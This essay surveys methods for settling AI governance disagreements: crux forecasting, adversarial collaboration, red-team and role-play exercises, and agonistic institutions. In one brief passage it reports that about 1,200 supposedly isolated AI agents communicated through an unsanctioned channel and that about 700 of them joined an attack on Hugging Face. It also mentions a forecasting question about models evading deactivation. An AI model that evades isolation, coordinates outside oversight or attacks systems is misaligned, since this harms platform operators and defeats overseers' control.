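This is how much better a forecaster should expect to score by using p instead of q, if p is right. The *value of information* of a crux is the average distance that the answer would move the forecaster:

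VOI = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now).

With logarithms to base 10, the example crux has a value of 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.244 to the same person. This is the maximum for any answer, and the crux provides about 5 percent of it. At least half of the concerned participants had a crux about this good. At least half of the sceptics had a crux that provided 9.5 percent or more of their maximum, but that maximum was much smaller because they were already nearly certain.

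A crux can also have no value, if learning the answer would not change a person's forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a participant called Eve puts the risk from AI at 3 percent whether or not a major cyberattack occurs. Six of the 33 questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the United States would require testing before AI systems are deployed and whether its economy would grow by more than 4 percent a year.

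Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the *value of discrimination* to see whether resolving a crux would bring two people closer together. They measure the disagreement between estimates a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), then subtract the disagreement expected after the crux resolves from the current disagreement. A positive result means the two people should end up closer, and a negative result means they should end up further apart.

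The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. These are the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking on this question, under the report's aliases.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
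|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if testers reach the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the calculation uses a figure between theirs, 22.2 percent (the geometric mean of their odds). On the logarithmic scale, their disagreement should shrink by 5.35 percent, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives a gap of 21.7 points, about 1 point narrower. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95 percent of the disagreement.

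The table also shows that the finding would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They should converge only because both think testers will probably find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. Other sceptics would react to the finding more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, but that sceptic saw only a 1 percent chance of the finding.

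Low scores like these are partly inevitable. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if people knew of a single question likely to remove most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

The most useful result for a convener may be about whose judgment each group trusts. Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates. The median sceptic would not react to this at all, and it was the question most likely to widen the gap between the groups. A panel of experts from one side is therefore a poor judge of a shared crux, however competent its members are.

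These rankings are uncertain. Each group had only eleven people, so many of the differences between questions could be due to chance. Participants' forecasts of their own reactions may also be unreliable. After ten minutes on the question, the concerned participants gave a median risk of 37 percent if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17 percent, so events that they had expected to raise their concern were now expected to lower it. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show what eight weeks of reading alone would have done.

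### What participants say

Few other collaborations have tracked their participants' beliefs so closely, but some participants have described the experience. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters.

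Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because they had to argue through every choice of method before starting. Conflicts were mostly minor or absent. Most thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances.

Beliefs changed less, with about 34 percent of scholars reporting that somebody's beliefs had shifted. Another 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory had proved right under different conditions. No scholar said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had not changed their view enough. Isch and colleagues know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

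The survey almost certainly makes the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished a project or was close to finishing one. Isch and colleagues also contacted people from a collaboration that had broken down, but none of them answered. Other failed collaborations probably left no published record. Respondents were also relying on memory, since nobody measured their beliefs before and after. Tetlock, who helped write both the survey and the report on AI risk, has long promoted the method.

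The practical advice is more dependable, because even satisfied participants had seen what nearly went wrong. They recommended signing a written agreement, almost like a contract, before the work starts, and involving junior colleagues who are less attached to either theory. Arbiters described pausing heated meetings and moving the two sides into separate email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

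AI may reduce some of this work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a dispute among psychologists over how people perceive minorities (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). In AI governance, a model could draft hundreds of candidate cruxes, and the parties could give quick forecasts on the best of them. The model could also check for ambiguous wording before anyone commits to a prediction. But many of these disputes involve the companies that make the models. If a lab is a party, its model should not be the only one proposing tests, and the arbiter should keep a record of the proposals that the parties rejected.

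### The joint statement of November 2025

Opponents can also collaborate by writing down what they agree on, without running a test. In April 2025, two widely read works gave opposite accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* described a rapid path to superintelligence, while *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. That November, five of their authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* through the magazine Asterisk.

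The idea came from a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Carlini and one author from each side looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations with the others. They then revised it several times until everyone accepted it as a fair account of their views.

The two sides' agreement depends on a distinction between current AI and "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and both accept that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They think it will probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail to book a flight in 2029.

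On policy, they agreed that nobody has found a way to make AI systems reliably act on human values, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important government decisions. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They all thought rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

The two sides left their main dispute open. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. The other side expects the need for real-world data and experience to slow progress down. They also disagree about whether people could control strong AGI by other means if its values were wrong. They said they were working on measures that would show early which of these futures was coming.

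Some of the shared forecasts have held up well, and the expected progress on benchmarks is arriving quickly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models scored 94 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by September 2026. He had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year, though he was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters. The forecast that strong AGI will not arrive before 2029 is still open.

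The forecast that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 has fared much worse. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) describes how the company gave a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372.

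In mathematics, then, the forecast failed more than two years early. A defender could reply that people chose the problems, or that mathematics is not a natural science. The statement defined neither "independently" nor "science", so that reply is hard to rule out. An arbiter would have asked for both definitions before anyone signed.

Another shared expectation was that AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, until strong AGI arrived. This also looks doubtful. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

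Agreement between opponents is usually better evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. But it offers little protection against a mistake they share. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Both sides of the joint statement reasoned from similar systems and recent trends, so they were likely to err in the same direction. A joint forecast therefore needs a probability, a date for checking it and a plan for what the parties will do if it fails. The policy agreements depend less on the forecast being right, because the authors chose measures they thought would make sense in either future.

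### Using the method in a dispute over ends

Practitioners use adversarial collaboration only for well-defined disagreements. One scholar in the survey would repeat it only if an experiment could distinguish between the hypotheses. No experiment can show whether human control matters more than doing good. However, most disputes about purpose include some questions that an experiment could answer, and the parties can separate these out.

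Suppose a lab and a critic are arguing over whether to limit daily use of AI companions, and they disagree about what the companions are for. The lab thinks companions should make people feel better, and the critic thinks they should help people be closer to one another. A convener could proceed as follows.

1. Each party names the outcome by which it would judge the policy, in terms that both can measure. The lab chooses loneliness, and the critic chooses time spent with friends. Neither may use a word such as "harmful", which would bring the dispute back in.
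2. They agree on a trial that measures both outcomes separately, since they would not agree on how to weight them in a single score.
3. Before the trial starts, each party commits in writing to a policy for every possible combination of results.

| Effect of unlimited use | Lab's policy | Critic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| More loneliness, less time with friends | Limit | Limit |
| More loneliness, no less time with friends | No limit needed by the critic's standard, but limit | No limit |
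| No more loneliness, less time with friends | No limit | Limit |
| No more loneliness, no less time with friends | No limit | No limit |

The trial can end the argument over policy if it finds both harms or neither. Suppose the parties agree that there is a 30 percent chance of both and a 35 percent chance of neither. The trial then has a 65 percent chance of leading them to support the same policy, although for different reasons. They can calculate this beforehand and decide whether the trial is worth running.

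In the remaining 35 percent of cases, the outcomes support different decisions. For example, users might feel no lonelier but see their friends less, so the lab would oppose a limit and the critic would want one. Both would accept the data, and more data would not resolve their disagreement about whether feeling better or being closer to other people matters more. But the parties now know in which circumstances that disagreement affects the decision.

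Some positions would not change with the result of any experiment. If the critic would limit use whatever the trial found, perhaps because they believe no company should profit from friendship, the convener should stop looking for a better experiment and choose a method that does not depend on one.

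## Red-team and blue-team policy exercises

Parties can test each other's plans even when no experiment would change their positions. In a policy exercise, a red team attacks a plan or plays the opponent, and a blue team defends the plan or carries it out. AI companies also use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, which test a product rather than a plan.

Three different designs share the name. Suppose a lab is planning to release a powerful new model.

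- In **devil's advocacy**, a critic looks for everything that could go wrong with the release. The critic doesn't have to propose an alternative.
- In **dialectical inquiry**, a second team assumes the opposite of what the lab assumes, for example that competitors would also wait, and writes a rival plan on that basis. The two teams then debate.
- In **role-play**, teams act as the lab, its competitors and governments, and respond to one another's moves.

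People often confuse a red team that checks evidence with a team that plays an adversary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls the second kind a "red cell". The difference matters because a team pretending to be a foreign government will not check the lab's evidence.

### How to run each design

The table shows the usual arrangements. The sponsor is whoever commissions the exercise.

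| | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Sponsor | Sponsor | Game designer, often with the sponsor |
| Who picks the teams | Sponsor or red-team leader | Sponsor splits the planning group | Organiser assigns the roles |
| Who judges | Sponsor | The two teams together | Facilitator |
| What comes out | A report to the sponsor | A revised plan and its assumptions | A discussion, sometimes a public summary |

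Devil's advocacy starts with a written plan and a list of its assumptions. The critic attacks both, the planners revise the plan, and they repeat this until the critic has no serious objections or the sponsor ends the exercise. The Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight people, including both experts on the subject and good analysts who are new to it, and a sponsor who is ready to act on the findings.

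Dialectical inquiry, which the management scholar Richard Mason introduced in 1969, has four steps.

1. Half of the group writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it.
2. The other half reverses the most important assumptions and writes the best plan it can for that situation.
3. Both halves present their plans and debate them.
4. Together they decide which assumptions have survived, and write a final plan based on those.

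In a role-play, the organiser writes a scenario and gives each team resources and usually an objective. In every round the teams choose their moves, and the facilitator decides the outcome. Afterwards the players discuss why they acted as they did.

### Whether structured conflict improves decisions

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that analysed a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary consensus. Judges rated the consensus groups' recommendations and assumptions lowest. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

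*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) suggests that conflict helps a group use what its members know. Groups that used either of two conflict methods produced significantly better work than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Later experiments had mixed results on which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though it took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation, using 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko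 took as a sign of long-term thinking. But investing more is not necessarily wiser, and only two groups of managers used each method. Participants also liked the conflict methods better than consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not (as summarised in De Dreu and Weingart, 2003). In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counts 52 studies since Mason's. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organisations favour dialectical inquiry. One possible reason is that leaders take part in real organisations but were left out of the experiments. Case studies also rarely show what would have happened without the method.

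The management researcher Cosier argues that a group may not need to write a rival plan to benefit from examining its assumptions. That may be true when everyone wants the same thing. But when the parties disagree about goals, a rival plan also keeps the sponsor's proposal from being the only one considered.

The research organisation RAND noted that US intelligence agencies strongly promoted structured techniques for analysis but had made little effort to test whether they improved it. A more basic limitation for AI governance is that the groups in the experiments were solving business problems with a common goal, so the results are weak evidence about people who want different things.

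### Assigned and sincere critics

A devil's advocate may not believe the criticism they make, which seems to make it less useful. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published experiments on this in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people favoured a low payment, as the participant did. In some groups, another person argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical.

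When participants in one experiment listed their thoughts, those who had heard a critic assigned to play devil's advocate had mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. In another experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, whether or not they knew what the advocate really thought.

Nemeth explains in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. Even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to disagree with the majority.

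A lab may have few sincere opponents of its plans on staff, but it can find plenty outside. Inviting them risks more intense conflict, and De Dreu and Weingart also report that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. An exercise with real opponents therefore needs stricter rules than one with colleagues.

### Two exercises shaped by their sponsors

The Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team to do "hatchet jobs". The best-known political example of red-teaming came after American intelligence failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The CIA's director, William Colby, proposed making devil's advocacy a formal part of intelligence analysis. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that the proposal led to no new office or procedure at the time, but that its lessons later helped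 the agencies set up other ways to challenge their own analysis.

In 1976 the CIA, then directed by George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write their own estimate of Soviet strategic aims from the same secret evidence its analysts used. A presidential advisory board had pressed for the exercise, and some of its members thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat. The outsiders, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. They acknowledged in their report that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the threat than the intelligence agencies had.

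Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The conclusion soon reached the press, and opponents of arms control used it to argue their case. Some of the details were badly wrong. Team B expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist anyway. Defenders of the exercise reply that CIA analysts had too readily assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It was reasonable to check that assumption, but a team whose members were chosen for the conclusion they were expected to reach could not check it fairly.

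In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a similar exercise for climate science. A red team would write a critique of a major scientific assessment, and a blue team would answer it in public. Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea and suggested televising the debate. Pruitt had already denied that carbon dioxide was a primary contributor to global warming, and his agency was trying to repeal limits on emissions from power stations. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, said the administration had asked it to help find scientists for the red team. The White House chief of staff, John Kelly, stopped the plan, and by early 2018 it was effectively over.

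Koonin argued that a public contest would show people how certain each finding was. Many climate scientists answered that peer review already tested the findings, and that two equal teams would make a fringe position look as if half the field held it. The format also suited a factual dispute better than Pruitt's dispute over emissions rules. Much of that dispute was about what costs to accept and for whose benefit, which a debate over the physics could not settle.

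One way to detect this kind of capture is to ask whether the sponsor would also pay for criticism from the opposite direction. In 1976 no team argued that the CIA was overestimating Soviet ambitions, and Pruitt did not propose a team to argue that official assessments underestimated warming. A lab that commissions a red team to test whether its safety rules are too strict should commission another to test whether they are too weak.

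### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or nationalising a company, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams commit to their choices before they see the others', and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides the results, using each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Every team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes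 everybody loses. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice helps determine whether it is safe.

In most games, companies raced each other, and governments reacted to the last problem while the next one was developing. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together in only a few games, and in those, at least one team usually cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI safety.

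Some games ended in conflict even after serious work on safety. The government that was behind in the AI race expected its rival's AI to spread the rival's values, and attacked to prevent that. Better safety research would not have stopped these attacks, because the attackers feared a system that worked as its owners intended. The facilitators came to see an agreement protecting each side's autonomy as critical. With such an agreement in place, they became more willing to accept China winning the race, which they considered far better than a global catastrophe.

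These ideas are interesting, but they are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The designers built the game so that companies would race unless governments acted early. After a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to cheat. The rules therefore account for some of the racing and cheating. They explain less of the refusal to delay, since teams were free to wait. However, players who waited risked losing the game, and deploying unsafe AI in it harmed nobody.

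The study has further limits, many of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. It draws on the experience of three facilitators who had helped create the game and who exchanged lessons while running it. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles interested in AI. Players from Europe and the United States often had to portray Chinese leaders, and even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. To separate the effect of the rules from the players' judgement, organisers could run the same scenario with different victory conditions and have someone outside the project record the results.

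### Exercises with an AI opponent

Other AI exercises have fed directly into forecasts. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Because the same people ran the exercises and wrote the scenario, a match between the two is not independent confirmation.

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a crisis game in which a version of ChatGPT, acting as Russia, played against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about a day of the crisis. The institute gave the model a list of Russian priorities, weights for the influence of different Russian institutions and a penalty for escalation.

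The AI created dilemmas for its opponents. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, and staged media footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep pushing, and others urged restraint.

Experts on Russia found the AI too calm. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, and it sometimes seemed to have no goal. It once proposed a UN environmental conference on the Arctic that served no clear Russian purpose. Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which rewarded caution and did not define Russia's goals.

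The model was already old when the institute used it, and no human team played the same scenario for comparison. A current model might well play more convincingly, but it would still need someone to tell it what its side wants. A convener who wants to use AI to represent an absent party, such as a foreign lab, should ask that party to write or correct its own objectives, because otherwise the players are negotiating with the convener's idea of their opponent.

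### An exercise for parties with different objectives

A red team normally helps its sponsor get what the sponsor wants. A lab's red team might find that thieves could steal a new model, and the lab would then improve its security and release the model. For a critic who thinks no company should decide alone to release a model, that outcome is worse than a failed plan, because the red team has made the release more likely to succeed.

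The sponsor could also ask the red team to question the objective, which might work when an organisation's leaders are undecided. But the sponsor would still choose the critics and decide whether to act on what they found, so the sponsor would be judging any objection to its own authority. Dialectical inquiry doesn't solve the problem either if both teams are looking for the best way to reach one company's goal. Role-play gives the teams different goals, but the game designer writes them.

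Opponents can change the design so that neither side's objective controls the exercise.

1. The parties agree on the decision, the deadline and the budget. Each side then states its own objective and writes a plan for it.
2. Each side attacks the other's plan, first by the objective of those who wrote it and then by its own. It writes up the two attacks separately.
3. The authors revise their plans.
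4. The sides swap roles. Each takes over the other's plan and tries to improve it for its original objective, and the original authors say whether it has succeeded.
5. The parties publish both plans, the attacks, the revisions and a list of what they still disagree about.

Each side picks its own team, and both teams get the same funding. No judge chooses a winner. An arbiter whom both sides accept checks factual claims, and the parties can send claims that need new evidence to an adversarial collaboration. The parties agree on publication rules before anyone knows the outcome.

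To make debate more objective, Chanin and Simko proposed a similar swap, called "dialectical exchange", in which two groups of planners would each argue for the other's plan. They had planners within one company in mind and did not test the idea. Nemeth's results are a reason to put the sincere attacks first, before anyone has to argue for a plan they don't believe in.

In a made-up example, a government agency with ten caseworkers receives 1,000 claims for disability benefits a week. It wants to pay the right people as quickly as possible, and plans to let an AI decide every claim, with caseworkers handling appeals. A claimants' group wants a person to be answerable for each refusal. It proposes that caseworkers decide every claim after reading a summary by the AI.

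The group attacks the agency's plan for falling short of the agency's own objective, because people whom the AI wrongly refused could wait months for an appeal. The agency makes the same kind of criticism of the group's plan. Caseworkers with 100 claims each in a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes per claim and would probably just follow the AI's summary, so no one would really be answerable.

Then they swap. To improve the group's plan, the agency suggests letting the AI approve the 700 clearest claims immediately. That leaves each caseworker 30 claims, with 80 minutes for each claim. The group accepts, since its objective is about refusals. To improve the agency's plan, the group suggests that a caseworker review every refusal before it takes effect. The agency agrees for difficult cases but still wants the AI to refuse claims that plainly don't qualify. They still disagree about ends,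 but the dispute now affects fewer than 300 claims a week instead of 1,000.

The swap can fail if one side deliberately offers useless improvements, which is why whoever wrote the original plan has to rate them. Some parties will also refuse to improve a plan they find immoral. A group that opposes autonomous weapons, for example, should be free to attack a plan for building them without having to improve it. Secrecy is a harder problem, because labs and governments may be unwilling to show opponents a realistic plan. An arbiter with access to the full version could at least confirm that the public one omits nothing that would change the argument.

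Even a fair exercise may end with two good plans, each achieving its own side's objective. If the parties can adopt only one, attacking the plans further won't help them choose.

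## Agonistic pluralism and institutions that keep disagreement open

When two parties want different things and can have only one policy, one of them has to lose. Deliberative theorists usually try to make the loss acceptable by giving the losers good reasons for the decision. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that some losers will never accept those reasons, and that a healthy democracy lets them keep contesting the decision. She calls her view agonistic pluralism, from *agon*, the Greek word for a contest.

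Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argues against the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Rawls held that people with different religions and moral outlooks could still agree on principles of justice. Habermas held that basic political questions have rational answers, and that people are more likely to reach them the more freely and equally they debate. Mouffe replies that neither found a subject or a procedure unaffected by people's conflicting values.

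### Mouffe's premises

Mouffe starts from the idea that every social order is the result of somebody's earlier victory, although people who grow up in it may take it for granted. She calls this kind of dominance hegemony. Because power also shapes the groups that take part in politics, nobody can remove it from public debate. All democrats can do is look for forms of power that fit democratic values better.

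*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It criticises them for presenting private commercial authority as a benefit to humanity, and proposes forums in which they would have to openly defend their interests as their own, on equal terms with everyone else's.

If every order rests on power, it is unclear why anyone should prefer a democratic one. *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (Knops, 2012) discusses two views. Fives argues that Mouffe has no independent standard for telling good political systems from bad ones. Gürsözlü defends her by arguing that agonism is a bid for power on behalf of democratic values, so its supporters may appeal to those values. This defense makes the theory more consistent but gives opponents of democracy no reason to support it. Mouffe largely accepts this. She thinks people become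 committed to democracy by living with its institutions and identifying with them, and that arguments about rationality do little to create democrats.

Mouffe's second premise is that every consensus excludes someone. To end a discussion, a group has to choose one option and reject the others, and she wants it to take responsibility for that choice instead of claiming that reason required it. For example, a statement that humanity has agreed to wait 60 years for superintelligence would leave out people who expect to die during the wait.

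Knops argues that Mouffe contradicts herself when she says that a universal rational consensus is impossible, because this is a universal claim and she gives everyone reasons to accept it. Knops also argues that if some agreements exclude fewer people than others, it must be possible to imagine one that excludes nobody.

Neither argument is conclusive. People can give reasons for a claim without believing that everyone could come to accept it, and the agreement that excludes the fewest people may still exclude some. In practice, the two theorists are closer than this exchange suggests, because Knops is willing to assume that any actual consensus is partial until someone shows otherwise. Whichever of them is right, a convener should ask who would reject the agreement and why.

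In 2009 the political theorist Eva Erman made a different objection. She argued that two people can only have a conflict over something if they understand each other well enough to see that they are arguing about the same thing, so conflict already depends on some of the shared understanding that deliberation builds. This is a good reason to have the parties restate each other's views before they debate, but it does not show that they will end up agreeing.

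In her third premise, Mouffe predicts that if politics offers no real choice between opposed positions, some people will lose interest and others will unite around causes that democratic institutions cannot easily manage. She calls the growth of religious, moral and ethnic fundamentalism a direct consequence of this lack of choice.

She does not test this prediction, and fundamentalism has many other possible causes. In *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, the political theorist Matthew Jones (2014) makes a related claim, that consensus politics breeds extreme individualism. His examples are the bankers behind the financial crisis and some of the looters in London in 2011, but these also have other explanations. Open conflict can also increase hostility.

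### From enemies to adversaries

Mouffe concludes that politics should turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries. People fight an adversary's ideas but accept the adversary's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". They may compromise, but only temporarily.

The two parties in the launch example could become adversaries in this sense. The party that wants to launch could say that equality means giving someone dying today the same chance of a long life as someone born later, while the party that wants to wait could say it means counting future generations as much as people now alive. Neither party can prove that its interpretation is right, but each can recognise the other's as an interpretation of equality.

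Knops points out that this arrangement needs a consensus too. Matthew Jones replies on Mouffe's behalf by comparing adversaries to chess players, who can play in very different styles but accept the same rules. The comparison helps, but chess players rarely disagree about whether a move is legal. Political opponents often accuse each other of rejecting equality altogether, and somebody has to decide whether the accusations are true.

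It is also unclear why enemies would agree to become adversaries. Jones thinks Mouffe doesn't explain this well enough, and notes that deeply divided societies may find the change hardest to make, though they could benefit most from it. Mouffe proposes multiplying the institutions and practices that lead people to identify with democracy, and giving their passions a democratic outlet. That might work over a generation, but it is little help to someone who has to convene a meeting soon.

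Others may reject the shared principles outright, as would a group that wanted to use AI to rule everyone else permanently. Mouffe, in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, still calls such people enemies and says they cannot take part in the agonistic contest. According to Jones, Mouffe said in a 2011 lecture that they should be excluded, but did not make clear whether they would lose their rights as citizens or only their influence. Jones would leave small groups alone, as the United States does with the Amish, and have the state act only if their numbers threatened social stability. But a group's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses when a few people with a powerful AI system could do great harm.

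John Dryzek, who helped develop the idea of meta-consensus, objected in 2005 that agonism gives no account of how a group should reach a decision. Mouffe can reply that adversaries accept common procedures, so a parliament can vote and the losers can try again at the next election. This reply works if everyone accepts the parliament's authority. In disputes about AI, the parties often disagree about who has the right to decide, so they have to settle that before her reply applies.

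### Five procedures for standing dissent

Agonism is not a procedure, and Jones warns that participants may have to write their own rules and will rarely have equal power in doing so. Five existing types of rule would give the losing parties some of what Mouffe wants for them.

1. A funded standing opposition, which the deciding body pays to challenge its policy.
2. Minority reports, which the body publishes together with the majority's report and in the same form.
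3. A right to reopen a decision if enough people ask.
4. An expiry date, after which a policy ends unless the body renews it.
5. A duty to publish reasons for refusing a formal demand.

Suppose a school district wants to replace half of its maths lessons with AI tutors. Most of the school board wants better maths results. A minority thinks children go to school partly to learn with other children, and would oppose the plan even if it raised results.

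The district could give the opponents access to the same data as the board and $200,000 a year to hire analysts. Britain has given opposition parties public money for their parliamentary work since 1975. Besides the cost, the district would risk staged conflict, because people whose salaries depend on opposing the tutors have a reason to continue after the district has met their concerns. The board might also choose weak critics or cut the budget when criticism hurts. It should therefore fix the sum for several years and fund people who already object. Funding existing objectors also fits Nemeth's finding that sincere dissenters stimulate more thought than assigned ones.

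A minority report takes less work and can matter long after the vote. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial segregation on trains. In 1954 the court ruled against segregation in schools. Giving two reports equal status can make a tiny group look like half the board, as many climate scientists feared when Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a televised debate on climate science. Each report should state how many people support it. Equal status makes more sense for a dispute about what schools are for than for one about whether test scores rose.

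The right to reopen a decision favours whoever is best organised. If the district requires 5,000 signatures, a union with 8,000 members can force a review, while the parents of 300 deaf children cannot do so alone, even if the tutors work badly for their children. If each review takes four months, three groups acting in turn could keep the policy under review all year. The district could set a lower threshold for people the policy directly affects, and allow only one review a year unless somebody produces important new evidence.

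An expiry date forces supporters to make their case again. If the tutors' contract ends after three years, opponents don't have to collect signatures. But teachers and suppliers will invest less in a system that may disappear, and boards can renew policies without much thought. Expiry also gives an advantage to anyone who can block a vote. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents won without passing a repeal. Some decisions cannot expire. If a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, it cannot get all the copies back.

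The duty to give reasons would address a problem that *Agonistic Arrangements* (Sivakumar, 2024) observed in California. The state's Air Resources Board has an advisory committee of environmental justice activists, who represent the communities that suffer most from pollution. At a meeting in 2024, the committee's co-chair asked, "What are we even doing here?" and said that the board's solutions did not match what those communities needed. The officials did not answer, and the meeting moved on.

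This was a dispute over ends. The board based its discussions with the committee on computer models that assumed market-based policies would produce just outcomes, while the activists wanted to put justice first. The activists had a permanent place in the discussions, but they had to express their objections in the terms of models they rejected. Sivakumar also describes how they risked helping the state appropriate their cause if they stayed, but would lose visibility and access to public resources if they left.

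A duty to reply would not have given the activists the policy they wanted, and officials can fill such replies with stock phrases. A useful reply has to state which facts the board disputes, which value it put first, and what would make it reconsider. Sivakumar's three years of fieldwork show how a consultation can leave a conflict unresolved, but do not test whether a written reply would have made the activists trust the process more.

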